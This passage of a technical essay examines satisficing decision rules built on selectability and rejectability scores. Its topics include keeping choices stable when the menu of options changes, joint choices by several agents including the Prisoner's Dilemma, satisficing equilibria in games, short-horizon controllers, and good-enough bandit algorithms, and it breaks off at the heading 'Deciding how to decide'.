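The simplest remedy is for the homeowner to calculate the scores once, from the first full menu, and keep them when plans drop out. Wall insulation then stays at .37 against .27 and still passes. An option's result no longer depends on which others remain, so the test and the net-score pick both satisfy contraction consistency on any menu drawn from the first one.

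If the homeowner adds a new plan, they can divide its figures by the old totals. Plan F would get a selectability of .90 and a rejectability of .30, and the scores would no longer sum to one. This does little harm for a single agent. Tchangani notes that his method doesn't strictly need scores that sum to one, because his decision makers don't influence each other.

Freezing the scores removes the guarantee that at least one option passes at b = 1. If wall and loft insulation both became unavailable, neither the windows nor the curtains would pass with frozen scores. With rescaled scores, the windows would pass, at .93 against .85, only because the curtains are even worse value. The frozen scores seem more useful in this case, because a homeowner using them would know to look for other plans.

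The weakness of freezing is that the first menu is arbitrary. If the first menu included the oak door, the windows continue to pass even after the door is removed. In the car example, the student would have to freeze the scaled attributes as well as the totals. Otherwise, if someone bought car 06, car 05 would become the cheapest, its scaled price would fall to zero, and it would pass at any value of b.

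A better remedy, when possible, is to set the exchange rate between benefit and cost using information from outside the menu, so that adding or removing options doesn't change whether a plan is worth its cost. Suppose electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour and the house needs heating on 150 days a year. A plan that saves 1 kilowatt-hour a day then saves $22.50 a year. If the homeowner wants a plan to pay for itself within four years, each kilowatt-hour saved per day is worth $90. Wall insulation is worth $3,330 and costs $2,700, and loft insulation is worth $1,980 and costs $1,400. The windows and the curtains are worth less than they cost.

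An agent can do the same thing with shares, as long as it adjusts b to cancel the effect of the totals. To keep a rate of $100 per daily kilowatt-hour, b has to be:

| Menu | b |
|---|---|
| The original four plans | 1 |
| Wall and loft insulation | .69 |
| The original four and the $10,000 door | 1.98 |

So an agent that keeps b at 1 on every menu changes how much it values heat each time the menu changes.

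With an outside rate, the rule becomes ordinary cost-benefit analysis, and the shares add nothing. The remedy also works only when such a rate is available. A homeowner can work one out from an electricity bill, but the student has no similar way to price road-holding.

The third remedy is to choose the option with the highest benefit-to-cost ratio. This rule needs neither b nor an exchange rate, satisfies contraction consistency, and gives the same result as repeated testing at b = 1. Tchangani includes it among his possible rules for the final pick, under the name "maximum caution index".

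But a ratio doesn't reflect size. A $10 roll of draught strip that saves half a kilowatt-hour a day has a ratio of 5 per $100, more than three times that of loft insulation, but a homeowner who bought only that would still have a cold house in winter. Ranking by ratio makes sense for someone who can buy several things from a fixed budget and needs to decide where to start. It works badly for a one-off choice, because it doesn't show whether a larger plan is worth the extra money. If saving a kilowatt-hour a day is worth $100, wall insulation saves $1,500 more in heat than loft insulation and costs $1,300 more, yet loft insulation has the better ratio.

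The ratio also depends on where the agent sets the zero point for costs. In Tchangani's example, car 06, whose scaled price is zero, ranks first. If the student measures prices from €0 and leaves the benefits unchanged, car 11 ranks first and car 06 falls to second from last.

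## Applying the rule when several agents decide together

When several agents decide together, the value of one agent's option can depend on what the others do. Stirling and colleagues therefore score joint options, which consist of one option for each agent. Each joint option gets a selectability and a rejectability, just as a single option does. The agents can then check whether a joint option passes for the group and whether each agent's part of it passes for that agent.

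### When two good choices make a bad pair

Stirling and colleagues use an abstract table to show that the two answers can conflict. As a concrete example, suppose Ann and Ben are planning a dinner. Ann will make a stew or a salad, and Ben will bring bread or a cake.

| Dinner | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability | Passes at b = 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stew and bread | .28 | .30 | no |
| Stew and cake | .40 | .30 | yes |
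| Salad and bread | .30 | .20 | yes |
| Salad and cake | .02 | .20 | no |

Ann's own scores for each of her options, called marginals, are the sums of the scores of the dinners that contain it. The stew has a selectability of .28 + .40 = .68 and a rejectability of .30 + .30 = .60, so it passes. The salad fails, with a selectability of .32 and a rejectability of .40. For Ben, bread passes (.58 against .50) and cake fails (.42 against .50).

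So when they judge separately, Ann makes the stew and Ben brings bread. But stew and bread together fail the joint test, at .28 against .30. Most of the stew's selectability comes from pairing it with cake, and more than half of the bread's comes from pairing it with salad.

Ann and Ben can resolve this by lowering b. Stew and bread passes once b falls to .28 ÷ .30, or about .933. At that value the salad still fails for Ann and the cake for Ben, so stew and bread is the only dinner that passes both for the pair and for each of them. Stirling and colleagues interpret the drop from 1 to .933 as a measure of how much the agents must compromise.

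Lowering b is questionable here, because if Ann and Ben stop at .933, they agree on stew and bread, the worst of the three dinners that pass. The two dinners that passed from the start both dominate it. Salad and bread is more selectable and less rejectable, and stew and cake is more selectable and no more rejectable.

*Socially Rational Models for Autonomous Agents* (Archibald, Stirling and Nokleby, 2008) improves on this by removing dominated joint options and giving each agent its own b, with another for the group. If Ben lowers his b to .84, cake passes for him and the two settle on stew and cake, while Ann's b and the group's stay at 1. Alternatively, Ann can lower hers to .80 and make the salad. The separate values show who is giving way and by how much. An agent can also refuse to lower its b below some limit, in which case the group may never agree.

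### A seat at the table

An option that passes for one agent always belongs to at least one joint option that passes for the group. Stirling and Moon call this the negotiation theorem.

The proof takes one addition. Suppose the stew failed in every dinner that contained it. Then

p<sub>S</sub>(stew, bread) < b p<sub>R</sub>(stew, bread) and p<sub>S</sub>(stew, cake) < b p<sub>R</sub>(stew, cake).

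Adding the two inequalities gives p<sub>S</sub>(stew) < b p<sub>R</sub>(stew), so the stew would fail for Ann too. So if it passes for Ann, it must pass in at least one dinner. The same argument works with separate values of b, provided the group's b is no higher than Ann's.

The theorem guarantees less than the phrase suggests. The dinner that accommodates Ann's stew is the one with cake, and cake fails for Ben. Stirling and Moon add that the agents can always reach a compromise by lowering b far enough. This is true only because every option, including salad and cake, passes at b = 0.

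When agents are completely independent, each joint score is the product of the individual scores, and a joint option can pass even if one of the individual options in it fails. Stirling and colleagues mistakenly state that the joint options that pass are exactly the combinations of individually passing options. Suppose two homeowners who have never met choose from the same four heating plans, at b = 1. New windows fail for the first (selectability .38, rejectability .50), and loft insulation passes for the second (.22 and .14). The combination has a joint selectability of .38 × .22 = .084 and a joint rejectability of .50 × .14 = .070, so it passes. The second homeowner's high ratio of selectability to rejectability makes up for the first's low one. Agents who want every member to be satisfied therefore have to run the individual tests too.

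### Building the scores from conditional statements

The dinner table simply supplied the joint scores. In general, Stirling and colleagues derive them from an interdependence function, which gives a share to every pair made up of a joint option x to select and a joint option y to reject. The shares sum to one, and the joint scores are its marginals:

p<sub>S</sub>(x) = Σ<sub>y</sub> p<sub>SR</sub>(x, y)

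p<sub>R</sub>(y) = Σ<sub>x</sub> p<sub>SR</sub>(x, y)

This function can describe cases in which one agent's benefits depend on another's costs, but specifying it takes 4 × 4 = 16 numbers for two agents with two options each, and 64 × 64 = 4,096 for three agents with four options each.

Few people could fill in such a table directly, so the designer builds it from statements of the form "if they reject this, they should select that". The rule for combining them comes from probability theory:

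p<sub>SR</sub>(x, y) = p<sub>S|R</sub>(x | y) × p<sub>R</sub>(y)

The first factor is the selectability of x, assuming the agents put all their rejectability on y. One agent's selectability can also depend on another's. For example, suppose Ann decides, before knowing Ben's wishes, to make the stew if he favours bringing cake and the salad otherwise. If Ben gives cake .7 of his selectability, the stew gets .7 of Ann's.

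Archibald and colleagues draw these dependencies as a network in which each agent appears twice, once as a "selecting self" and once as a "rejecting self". In their three-agent example, the first agent's selecting self influences three of the other selves, and the second agent's selecting self influences the remaining two. If every agent has two options, the designer has to specify 11 numbers instead of the 63 needed for an unrestricted function. This reduction depends on most agents ignoring most others. Stirling and Moon say there is no general procedure for building the function. They advise designers to start from the conditional statements they want and leave out every dependency that doesn't matter.

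### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Stirling and colleagues apply the method to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two prisoners, held separately, can each stay silent or confess. If both stay silent, both get short sentences. If both confess, both get medium ones. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence.

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does, so two prisoners who care only about their own sentences both confess, even though both would prefer mutual silence. Mutual confession is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither prisoner can gain by changing only their own choice. In laboratory experiments, though, people cooperate fairly often, even when they play once and can't communicate.

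The satisficing version associates selectability with shorter sentences for the individual and rejectability with longer sentences for the group. Two numbers describe the prisoners' shared attitude:

- **Dissociation, d,** is the value they place on rejecting mutual silence. It is high if they would sooner go their separate ways.
- **Vulnerability, v,** is the value they place on rejecting mutual confession. It is high if each will risk a long sentence in the hope of a short one for both.

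The rejectabilities of mutual silence and mutual confession can't add up to more than 1, and the two outcomes in which only one prisoner confesses share the remainder equally. Three conditional statements then fix the selectabilities. If the prisoners reject mutual silence, they should both confess. If they reject an outcome in which only one confesses, they should both confess. If they reject mutual confession, they should both stay silent.

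Mutual silence therefore gets a selectability of v, and mutual confession gets d + (1 − d − v) = 1 − v.

| Outcome | Joint selectability | Joint rejectability |
|---|---|---|
| Both silent | v | d |
| Both confess | 1 − v | v |
| Only the first confesses | 0 | (1 − d − v) ÷ 2 |
| Only the second confesses | 0 | (1 − d − v) ÷ 2 |

At b = 1, mutual silence passes if v ≥ d. Mutual confession passes if 1 − v ≥ v, which means v ≤ ½. So only confession passes when v is below d, only silence passes when v is above ½, and both pass in between. The one-sided outcomes fail unless d + v = 1, in which case their scores are both zero, so they pass at any b.

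Stirling and colleagues give a single answer on each boundary, choosing confession at v = d and silence at v = ½. Both outcomes pass the test on both lines, so the single answer comes from filtering out dominated options. At v = d the two outcomes are equally rejectable and confession is more selectable, while at v = ½ they are equally selectable and silence is less rejectable. Where the lines meet, at d = v = ½, the outcomes have identical scores and both remain.

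For one prisoner alone, silence has a selectability of v and a rejectability of

d + (1 − d − v) ÷ 2 = (1 + d − v) ÷ 2.

It passes if 2v ≥ 1 + d − v, or v ≥ (1 + d) ÷ 3. Confession passes if v ≤ (1 + d) ÷ 3, so both pass only on the line itself. With d at .1, the line is at about .37:

| Vulnerability | Passes jointly | Passes for one prisoner alone |
|---|---|---|
| .05 | Both confess | Confess |
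| .3 | Both silent, both confess | Confess |
| .4 | Both silent, both confess | Stay silent |
| .6 | Both silent | Stay silent |

When both outcomes pass the joint test, the prisoners must still choose one. Stirling and colleagues note that confession is more selectable, while silence is less rejectable. Choosing by net score gives the same answer as the individual test, because silence's net score, v − d, is greater than confession's, (1 − v) − v, exactly when v is greater than (1 + d) ÷ 3. At a vulnerability of .3, both methods lead to mutual confession, although mutual silence was also good enough for the pair.

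The ordinary solution is the special case where d is 1 and v is 0. The prisoners can reach some conclusions without exact values. If they know only that v exceeds d, they know that mutual silence passes.

### Is it still the same game?

A game theorist would object that these prisoners are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In standard theory, a player's payoffs already reflect everything the player cares about, including other people, so caring about each other's sentences changes the prisoners' payoffs and therefore the game.

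Ordinary payoffs can produce much the same result. Suppose each prisoner serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. Let each prisoner count a year of the other's sentence as half a year of their own. If the other stays silent, a prisoner's total is 1.5 years for staying silent and 5 for confessing. If the other confesses, the total is 10 years for staying silent and 7.5 for confessing. The Nash equilibria are therefore mutual silence and mutual confession, the same two outcomes that pass jointly in the middle range of v.

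The scores also leave out the temptation that creates the dilemma. Going free while the other stays silent is the best result a prisoner can get, yet its selectability is zero under the conditional statements. The formulas don't include the lengths of the prison sentences, so doubling the maximum sentence wouldn't change the answer unless the prisoners revised d or v.

Stirling and Moon reply that rewriting the payoffs is "little more than a device to trick individual rationality" into looking unselfish. Archibald and colleagues develop the point with the Ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other a share of some money, and neither gets anything if the second player refuses. Standard theory predicts that the first player will offer the minimum and the second will accept, but real players often offer fair shares and refuse unfair ones. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt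 explained this by adding a dislike of inequality to the payoffs. Archibald and colleagues say that this "fundamentally changes the game", and give the second player an index of indignation instead. They regard the index as an attribute of the player, whereas altered payoffs redefine what the player wants.

The distinction is hard to see in the arithmetic. In the model, accepting a low offer has a selectability of 1 minus the indignation index and a rejectability equal to the index. A player who looks at these scores after receiving a low offer accepts it if the index is at most ½. Payoffs that include a suitable dislike of unfair offers would lead to the same choice.

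Their reply is stronger where one agent's preferences depend on another's. Archibald and colleagues distinguish categorical altruism, which means always giving way, from conditional altruism, which means giving way only if the other person wants to take advantage of it. Ann's rule about the stew is conditional. They argue that ordinary utilities can't express it, because such utilities depend on what other people do, not on what they prefer. A game theorist could answer that Ann's payoffs may depend on Ben's preferences, as on any other fact about the situation. Even so, conditional statements are a convenient way to write such preferences down.

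This doesn't solve the problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma result, in which d and v are fixed numbers that both prisoners share. The analysis shows how prisoners with certain attitudes would behave, but it doesn't resolve the dilemma between purely self-interested prisoners. That limitation matters less to an engineer designing machines to cooperate, who can choose their attitudes.

Stirling's later work on conditional games keeps the conditional preferences and makes them more general. Stirling and Felin (2013), in *Game Theory, Conditional Preferences, and Social Influence*, describe an employee who has a separate ranking of the outcomes for each outcome the manager might favour. They prove that the multiplication rule from probability theory is the right way to combine such preferences under three conditions:

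- Influence never runs in a circle.
- Raising one of the values being combined never lowers the result.
- The result is the same whether the employee's preferences depend on the manager's or the other way round.

The last condition is demanding. As they point out, it fails if the manager would never take the employee's views into account.

Their 2013 paper replaces the selectability and rejectability scores with one utility per player. A compromise must give each player at least what that player could guarantee alone and also meet a minimum for the group. *Satisficing, preferences, and social interaction* later combined conditional preferences with the trade-off between cost and failure.

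### Settling for one of the top few actions

Pradelski and Tarbush (2026), in *Satisficing Equilibrium*, apply "good enough" to games, but do not score costs or groups. Each player i has a whole number k<sub>i</sub> and is satisfied with any of their k<sub>i</sub> best actions, given what the others are doing. A satisficing equilibrium is a set of actions, one per player, with which every player is satisfied. If every k<sub>i</sub> is 1, this is a pure Nash equilibrium, meaning a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises.

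In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Both get what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 extra. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, because at least one player can always gain by changing their request. But if each player will accept either the best or the second-best action (k = 2), both asking for 20 is an equilibrium. The best reply to 20 is 19, which brings in 39 shekels, and the second best is 20. In the only other equilibria, one player asks for 20 and the other for 19. In experiments, people also tend to ask for high amounts.

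Such an equilibrium doesn't always exist. Pradelski and Tarbush's results imply that some games with two players and ten actions per player have none, even if both players accept any of their top five actions. If both accept any of their top six, every such game has one.

Most games with many players need far less slack. Pradelski and Tarbush consider equilibria in which one player takes a first- or second-best action and everyone else takes their best. They prove that the share of games without such an equilibrium shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows. By contrast, only about 63% of games have a pure Nash equilibrium. The exponential result depends on letting any player be the one who settles for second best. If that player is chosen in advance, only about 86% of games with many players have such an equilibrium.

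These figures assume that every possible pattern of preferences is equally likely, which may not be true of real games. The error bound in the proof is also useful only for fairly large groups. When each player has two actions, the bound gives no guarantee for 10 players, but it guarantees that the result holds in at least 98% of games with 25.

Another of their theorems guarantees a satisficing equilibrium in any game where the players' rankings are close enough to a common ranking of outcomes. The condition is that, given what the others are doing, no player ranks an action k or more places lower than the common ranking does. The outcome at the top of the common ranking is then a satisficing equilibrium, because each player's action in it is among their top k. Pradelski and Tarbush give the example of firms that all prefer production processes with less congested inputs, but whose rankings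 differ slightly because each also likes to use the same process as a particular competitor. If k is 2 for every firm, a satisficing equilibrium must exist, though a pure Nash equilibrium may not.

This standard needs only a ranking, so players don't have to measure benefits and costs or put them on a common scale. But a ranking doesn't show how large the differences between actions are. With k at 2, a player's second-best action counts as good enough even if it is disastrous, while the third-best doesn't, even if it is almost as good as the best. A benefit-cost test can reject the disastrous action if b is high enough, and can accept three nearly equal actions if they are all worth their cost. Like Simon's aspiration level, k also comes from outside the option being judged, and Pradelski and Tarbush leave a theory of how players arrive at it to future work.

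The two approaches also evaluate group decisions differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual silence can pass Stirling and colleagues' joint test even though either prisoner could go free by confessing. Pradelski and Tarbush use no group score and check only whether each player is content with their own action. Under their rule, mutual confession is the only equilibrium when k is 1, but every outcome is an equilibrium when k is 2, because each prisoner has only two actions.

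## What the rule saves and costs an agent with limited computation

Satisficing could save an agent work in three ways:

- it could examine fewer options, by stopping before it has seen everything on offer;
- it could look less far ahead, by predicting only the next few steps;
- it could compare options more simply once it has examined them.

Simon's house seller examines fewer options by taking the first offer that reaches the aspiration level. The two-score test doesn't by itself let an agent stop early like this, because the agent needs totals for the whole menu before it can test even one option.

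The test doesn't make the comparison much shorter either. To find the best of 20 options, a maximiser works out 20 utilities and makes 19 comparisons. An agent using the two-score test works out 20 benefits and 20 costs, adds up both lists and makes 20 comparisons, and may still have to choose among the options that pass. Running 20 tests is less work than comparing the million or so sets of options the agent could keep, but a maximiser looking for a single option doesn't have to consider those sets.

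The agent does save the work of deciding how much a unit of benefit is worth, because the totals supply an exchange rate.

### Testing options as they arrive

Suppose the installers visit one at a time, and the homeowner has to accept or refuse each plan before seeing the next. The homeowner could calculate the shares from running totals of the plans seen so far. The first plan then accounts for all of the benefit and all of the cost. Both its scores are 1, so the homeowner accepts it whenever b is at most 1, even if it is the $10,000 oak door.

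If b is above 1, the first plan fails however good it is. With b = 1.2, a homeowner who sees the plans in order from A to D refuses the windows and accepts wall insulation, which at that point has a selectability of 37 ÷ 75 = .49 and a rejectability of 27 ÷ 77 = .35. But if the order is loft insulation, wall insulation, windows and then curtains, the homeowner refuses all four. Loft insulation fails because it came first, and wall insulation fails because the loft plan has raised the standard. Both would have passed if the homeowner had collected all four quotes before testing any.

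Fixing the standard in advance avoids this. At the earlier rate of $90 per daily kilowatt-hour, based on a four-year payback, the homeowner rejects the windows, accepts wall insulation and doesn't need the other two quotes.

This shortens the search but brings back an aspiration level: the homeowner accepts any plan that saves at least 1 kilowatt-hour a day for every $90. Unlike Simon's level, it applies to the ratio of benefit to cost, so a more expensive plan has to save more heat. The homeowner still needs a reason to set the payback period at four years. With a six-year period, the homeowner would have bought the windows from the first installer, and with a three-year period, would have refused both windows and wall insulation and taken loft insulation. Businesses use similar standards. Artinger and colleagues cite a study of developers of office towers and malls, who invest if they can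 get at least a set percentage return within two or three years.

An agent can also learn a standard from the first few options. In the secretary problem, an employer interviews candidates in random order, must hire or reject each one on the spot, and wants the best one. The employer is most likely to succeed by rejecting roughly the first 37% and then hiring the first candidate who is better than all of those. The homeowner could set a standard from the first few quotes in the same way. The standard would reflect what installers charge, but the homeowner would have to pass up the first few plans, and one of them might be the best.

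An adjustable aspiration level does not always shorten the search. Wall (2021), in *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing*, simulated organisations with 12 yes-or-no decisions divided among four managers. Satisficing managers adjusted both their aspiration levels and the number of alternatives they would examine, as Simon had suggested. Wall compared them with managers who looked at two small changes each period and never knowingly accepted a worse result.

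When the managers' decisions didn't affect each other, the satisficing organisations averaged .993 of the best possible performance, against .951 for the others. But each manager soon became willing to examine nearly six of the seven available alternatives, because a manager who had already found the best solution had no way of knowing it. When the decisions did affect each other, the satisficing organisations did worse, averaging .855 against .890. Each manager reacted to what colleagues had done in the previous period, which gave the colleagues a reason to change again. The satisficing organisations changed something in 60% of periods, compared with 11% for the others.

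### Looking only a few steps ahead

Looking less far ahead is most useful to a controller. To find the optimal inputs for a machine, a controller generally has to plan the whole run, because an input that helps now may leave the machine badly placed later. A receding-horizon controller plans just a few steps, applies the first input, checks the machine's new state, and plans again. In their 1998 paper, Goodrich and colleagues built receding-horizon controllers that picked inputs by net score, and tested the controllers in simulation on three problems.

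One test problem was a linear regulator, a textbook problem in which the controller brings an unstable system to rest with little effort. The aim is to minimise a total that combines squared distance from rest with squared effort. Engineers can calculate the optimal controller exactly, so it makes a good benchmark. With a lookahead of one step, the two-score controller's total was about 4% higher than the optimum.

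The two-score controller didn't save any computation. The optimal controller multiplies the system's current state by a few numbers that engineers can work out once, in advance. The two-score controller inverts one matrix and does seven matrix multiplications at each step, though this is still little work for a computer.

In Zermelo's problem, a controller steers a boat through strong currents to reach an island as quickly as possible. Headings that take the boat quickly towards the island get a high selectability, and those on which it moves slowly get a high rejectability. With one step of lookahead, the controller did not find a route that let the boat gain speed by crossing to the other side of an axis. With two steps, it found this route, and the boat took about 17% longer than on the optimal path.

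The two-step controller needed more computation than the optimal solution. Goodrich and colleagues had no formula for its best heading, so it had to search a list of headings at each step. They argue that the method is more useful when currents are too complicated to find the optimal path easily.

The remaining problem was an inverted pendulum, a rod attached to a cart that the controller can push left or right. The rod starts hanging down, and the controller has to swing it upright, balance it there and bring the cart back to its starting point. Goodrich and colleagues cite an earlier controller that balanced the rod 90% of the time, but only when the rod started within 80 degrees of upright and was moving slowly enough. Their own controller swung the rod higher and higher until it could balance the rod upright. It also succeeded when the rod's mass changed at random during the run.

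This is the most promising of the three results, because calculating the optimal inputs would have required knowing the rod's mass at every future moment. For the same reason, the controller couldn't be compared with an optimum, so the simulations don't show how much effort it wasted. The designers also had to choose weights linking the rod's position to the cart's, and those weights made the force jump whenever the rod swung through its lowest point.

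None of the three experiments separates the effect of the two scores from that of the short horizon. At any one step, choosing the highest net score is the same as minimising error plus a weight times effort, but the two-score controller's weight changes from step to step because the totals change. Comparing it with a controller that looked equally far ahead but kept the weight fixed would have shown whether changing the weight helps. Goodrich and colleagues compared their controllers only with the optimum, and noted that other short-horizon methods perform similarly on the linear problem.

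### Looking ahead to the end

Goodrich and colleagues also proved that their controller matches the optimal one if it looks ahead to the end of the run. One theorem covers problems like the regulator, with squared errors and squared effort, and another covers problems like the boat's, where the aim is to arrive as soon as possible.

The reasoning for the regulator is short. Let E(u) be the final error after input u and C(u) the cost of the effort. The controller subtracts the error from a constant k and divides by a total N<sub>S</sub> to get selectability, and divides the effort by a total N<sub>R</sub> to get rejectability. The net score is

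p<sub>S</sub>(u) − b p<sub>R</sub>(u) = (k − E(u)) ÷ N<sub>S</sub> − b C(u) ÷ N<sub>R</sub>.

Multiplying by N<sub>S</sub> and dropping the constant doesn't change which input comes first, so the controller minimises

E(u) + b (N<sub>S</sub> ÷ N<sub>R</sub>) C(u).

The optimal controller minimises E(u) + C(u). The two expressions are identical when b = N<sub>R</sub> ÷ N<sub>S</sub>, because this value of b cancels the effect of dividing by the totals.

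The heater from the earlier example shows why b matters. Suppose it runs for only ten minutes, so looking one step ahead covers the whole problem. The aim is to minimise the squared error plus the squared power. The totals are 17.3 and 14, so b should be 14 ÷ 17.3, or about 0.81.

| Power | Squared error | Squared power | Total cost | Net score at b = .81 | Net score at b = .1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
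| 1 | 9 | 1 | 10 | −.05 | .00 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | .24 | .44 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 9 | .01 | .46 |

At b = .81, the controller picks power 2, which has the lowest total cost. At b = .1, the controller still picks power 3 after looking ahead to the end, although its total cost is nearly twice as high.

The theorems make the method more credible because they show that it doesn't steer towards the wrong goal when it looks far enough ahead and has the right b. But a controller that looks ahead to the end gives up the computational saving that made the short horizon attractive. The theorems also don't show how much a controller loses by looking only one or two steps ahead, or how quickly that loss shrinks as it looks further.

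### When simple rules do well

Whether a rule of thumb can beat a more elaborate method depends on how much the agent knows. Artinger and colleagues distinguish risk from uncertainty. Under risk, the agent knows all its options, everything that might happen and the probability of each outcome, like the house seller who knew the chances of a higher offer. Satisficing is then usually worse than maximising, although the optimal search rule often takes the form of an aspiration level. Under uncertainty, as in Savage's example of planning a picnic, the agent cannot list everything that might happen.

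Under uncertainty, or when a problem is too large to solve exactly, simple rules can match or beat complex ones. Artinger and colleagues describe several comparisons:

- Predicting that a customer will buy again only if their last purchase was recent enough did better across 60 datasets than complex machine-learning methods that used more information.
- In 20 datasets, choosing between two options by the most reliable attribute on which they differed described past cases less accurately than multiple regression did, but predicted new cases more accurately.
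- To find a short route through 50 cities, a traveller would have to compare more than 10<sup>62</sup> routes to be sure of the best. Always going to the nearest unvisited city can give an excellent one.

Simple rules can predict better than complex models because they have fewer quantities to estimate. A complex model can fit chance patterns in past data that don't recur.

One of their examples, a rule for judging new business ventures, resembles the two-score rule. It counts a venture's good and bad points separately, and calls the venture promising if it has enough good points and few enough bad ones. It was right 83% of the time, against 79% for a linear model, which is some evidence that people can judge well with separate counts of good and bad points. But unlike the two-score rule, it compares each count with a preset level rather than with the other count.

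There is also evidence that businesses use aspiration levels. Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025), in *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, studied 628 used-car dealers through online prices and interviews. They found that 97% set a high initial price, kept it for a while, and then lowered it until the car sold. As a result, a dealer may price two nearly identical cars differently because one has been for sale longer and has already had a price cut.

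A standard economic model, in which each dealer's price is the best response to the others' prices, described the market as a whole but didn't predict these pairs. Artinger and Gigerenzer also found some evidence that the dealers' rule can earn higher profits than the model's pricing strategy.

The complaint that aspiration levels are arbitrary is only partly true of the dealers, who adapt their starting prices, the time between cuts and the size of the cuts to local conditions. For example, they wait less before cutting a price where there are more people and more competing dealers, because they can tell sooner that a car won't sell. A dealer who has sold many cars has some basis for choosing a level, but a homeowner who buys insulation once in 30 years doesn't, so a standard based on the quotes is more useful to the homeowner.

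### Learning which options are good enough

The two-score test assumes that the agent knows each option's benefit and cost. In a bandit problem, the agent has to learn about its options by trying them. The name comes from slot machines, once called one-armed bandits. In each round, a player chooses one of several machines without knowing their average payouts. Trying a new machine provides information but may lose money, and staying with a familiar one may mean missing a better machine.

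The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected amount the player loses by not playing the best machine in every round. If the player has no prior knowledge of the payouts, regret must keep growing, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This minimum rate is slow, since the logarithm only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

*Satisficing in multi-armed bandit problems* (Reverdy, Srivastava and Leonard, 2015) replaces the aim of finding the best slot machine with that of finding one that is good enough. The player sets a threshold for a machine's average payout and decides how confident to be that the machine reaches it. A player who insists on certainty has to keep exploring forever, but one who accepts a small chance of error can stop after a finite number of tries.

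Later work measures the shortfall below the threshold. If S is the threshold and r<sub>t</sub> is the average payout of the machine played in round t, satisficing regret over T rounds is the expected value of

Σ<sub>t</sub> max(S − r<sub>t</sub>, 0).

Suppose three machines pay $8, $7 and $4 on average, and the threshold is $6. Playing the $7 machine for 1,000 rounds gives an ordinary regret of $1,000 and a satisficing regret of zero. Low satisficing regret shows only that the player has rarely fallen below the threshold, which may be far below the best machine's average.

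Tamatsukuri and Takahashi (2018), in *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret*, studied a simple rule of this kind. For each machine, the player subtracts the aspiration level from the average payout so far and multiplies the result by the number of times it has tried that machine. It then plays the machine with the highest score. The rule favours machines the player has tried less when no average reaches the aspiration level, and machines it has tried more when several do.

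They showed that ordinary regret also stays below a fixed limit if the aspiration level is halfway between the average payouts of the best and second-best machines. But to set such a level, the player must know roughly what the best machines pay. Only the best machine meets that level, so satisficing is then the same as optimising, as *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) points out.

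If at least one machine exceeds the threshold, satisficing regret can stay below a fixed limit however many rounds the player plays. Michel and others proved this in 2023 for a finite number of machines. *Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (Feng, Ma and Zhu, 2026) extends the result to players with limited resources. For example, the operator of a cloud service may want to answer at least 95% of requests within a tenth of a second without exceeding a fixed computing budget.

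Resource limits create two difficulties. Good rounds can't make up for bad ones, because satisficing regret counts every shortfall separately. And a policy that stays within budget on average may run out early by bad luck. Their algorithm handles both:

1. Hold back part of the budget as a reserve.
2. Run an ordinary learning algorithm for a while, and average its choices to get a candidate policy, which may mix several options at random.
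3. Use the candidate repeatedly while checking its performance and resource use.
4. If the data no longer support the conclusion that it meets the threshold and stays within budget, start again with a longer learning period.

If a policy within the resource limit meets the performance threshold, the algorithm's satisficing regret stays below a fixed bound. If none does, its ordinary regret still grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Like the two-score rule, the algorithm considers benefits and drawbacks separately, but it doesn't weigh them against each other because someone has set a minimum for performance and a maximum for resource use.

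These fixed limits depend on payouts not changing. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that if payouts can change even once at an unknown time, satisficing regret generally has to grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. A player who reacts quickly to bad results will sometimes abandon a good machine by mistake, with more chances to do so in a longer game, but one who reacts slowly stays too long with a machine that has become bad. A fixed limit is still possible if one machine always exceeds the threshold and no machine that meets it ever falls below it.

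The two-score test would be harder to use in a bandit problem than a preset threshold, because the player would have to estimate the benefits and costs of every machine, including the bad ones, to find out what counts as good enough. But at b = 1 at least one machine would always meet the standard, whereas a preset threshold may be too high for any machine to meet.

### Endless lists of options

A search may also have no natural end, since job offers, house listings and film recommendations can keep coming for as long as someone keeps looking. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, ask which rules a computer could follow on an endless list. They assume a finite number of different options, which can appear in any order and any number of times.

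A rule that always picks the best option on the list is not computable, meaning that no program can follow it and be sure of finishing. If the list doesn't contain the agent's favourite option, the agent never stops, because it can never rule out that that option will appear next.

Simon's basic rule has the same problem if nothing satisfactory ever arrives and the agent doesn't lower its level. Bhardwaj and Chatterjee therefore study a satisficing rule with a limit on attention. The agent takes the first option that is at least as good as its threshold. If none of the first k options qualifies, it takes the best of those k. An agent can also maximise within this limit by choosing the best of the first k options. Both rules are computable because the search is limited.

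They also prove that any rule that stops on every list has a single limit on search length that holds for all lists. Suppose there were no such limit. Then for any number, some list would make the agent examine more options than that. Because there are only finitely many options, infinitely many of these lists must begin with the same one. Infinitely many of those must also share a second option, and so on. Together, these shared options form a list on which the agent never stops, which contradicts the assumption that the rule stops on every list.

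Even a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, can therefore follow any such rule. It could use one state for each possible beginning of a list, though this may take many states. With four options and a limit of ten, it would take about 1.4 million. The satisficing rule needs far fewer, because the machine only has to store the best option so far and how many it has checked.

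The two-score test works poorly on endless lists. The totals grow without end, so the agent would have to use running totals. It would then accept the first option it sees if b is at most 1, and might never stop if b is higher. For example, if b is above 1 and the same plan keeps arriving, the latest one always has equal selectability and rejectability, so it fails the test. To be sure of stopping, the agent needs a separate limit on search.

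### Deciding how to decide

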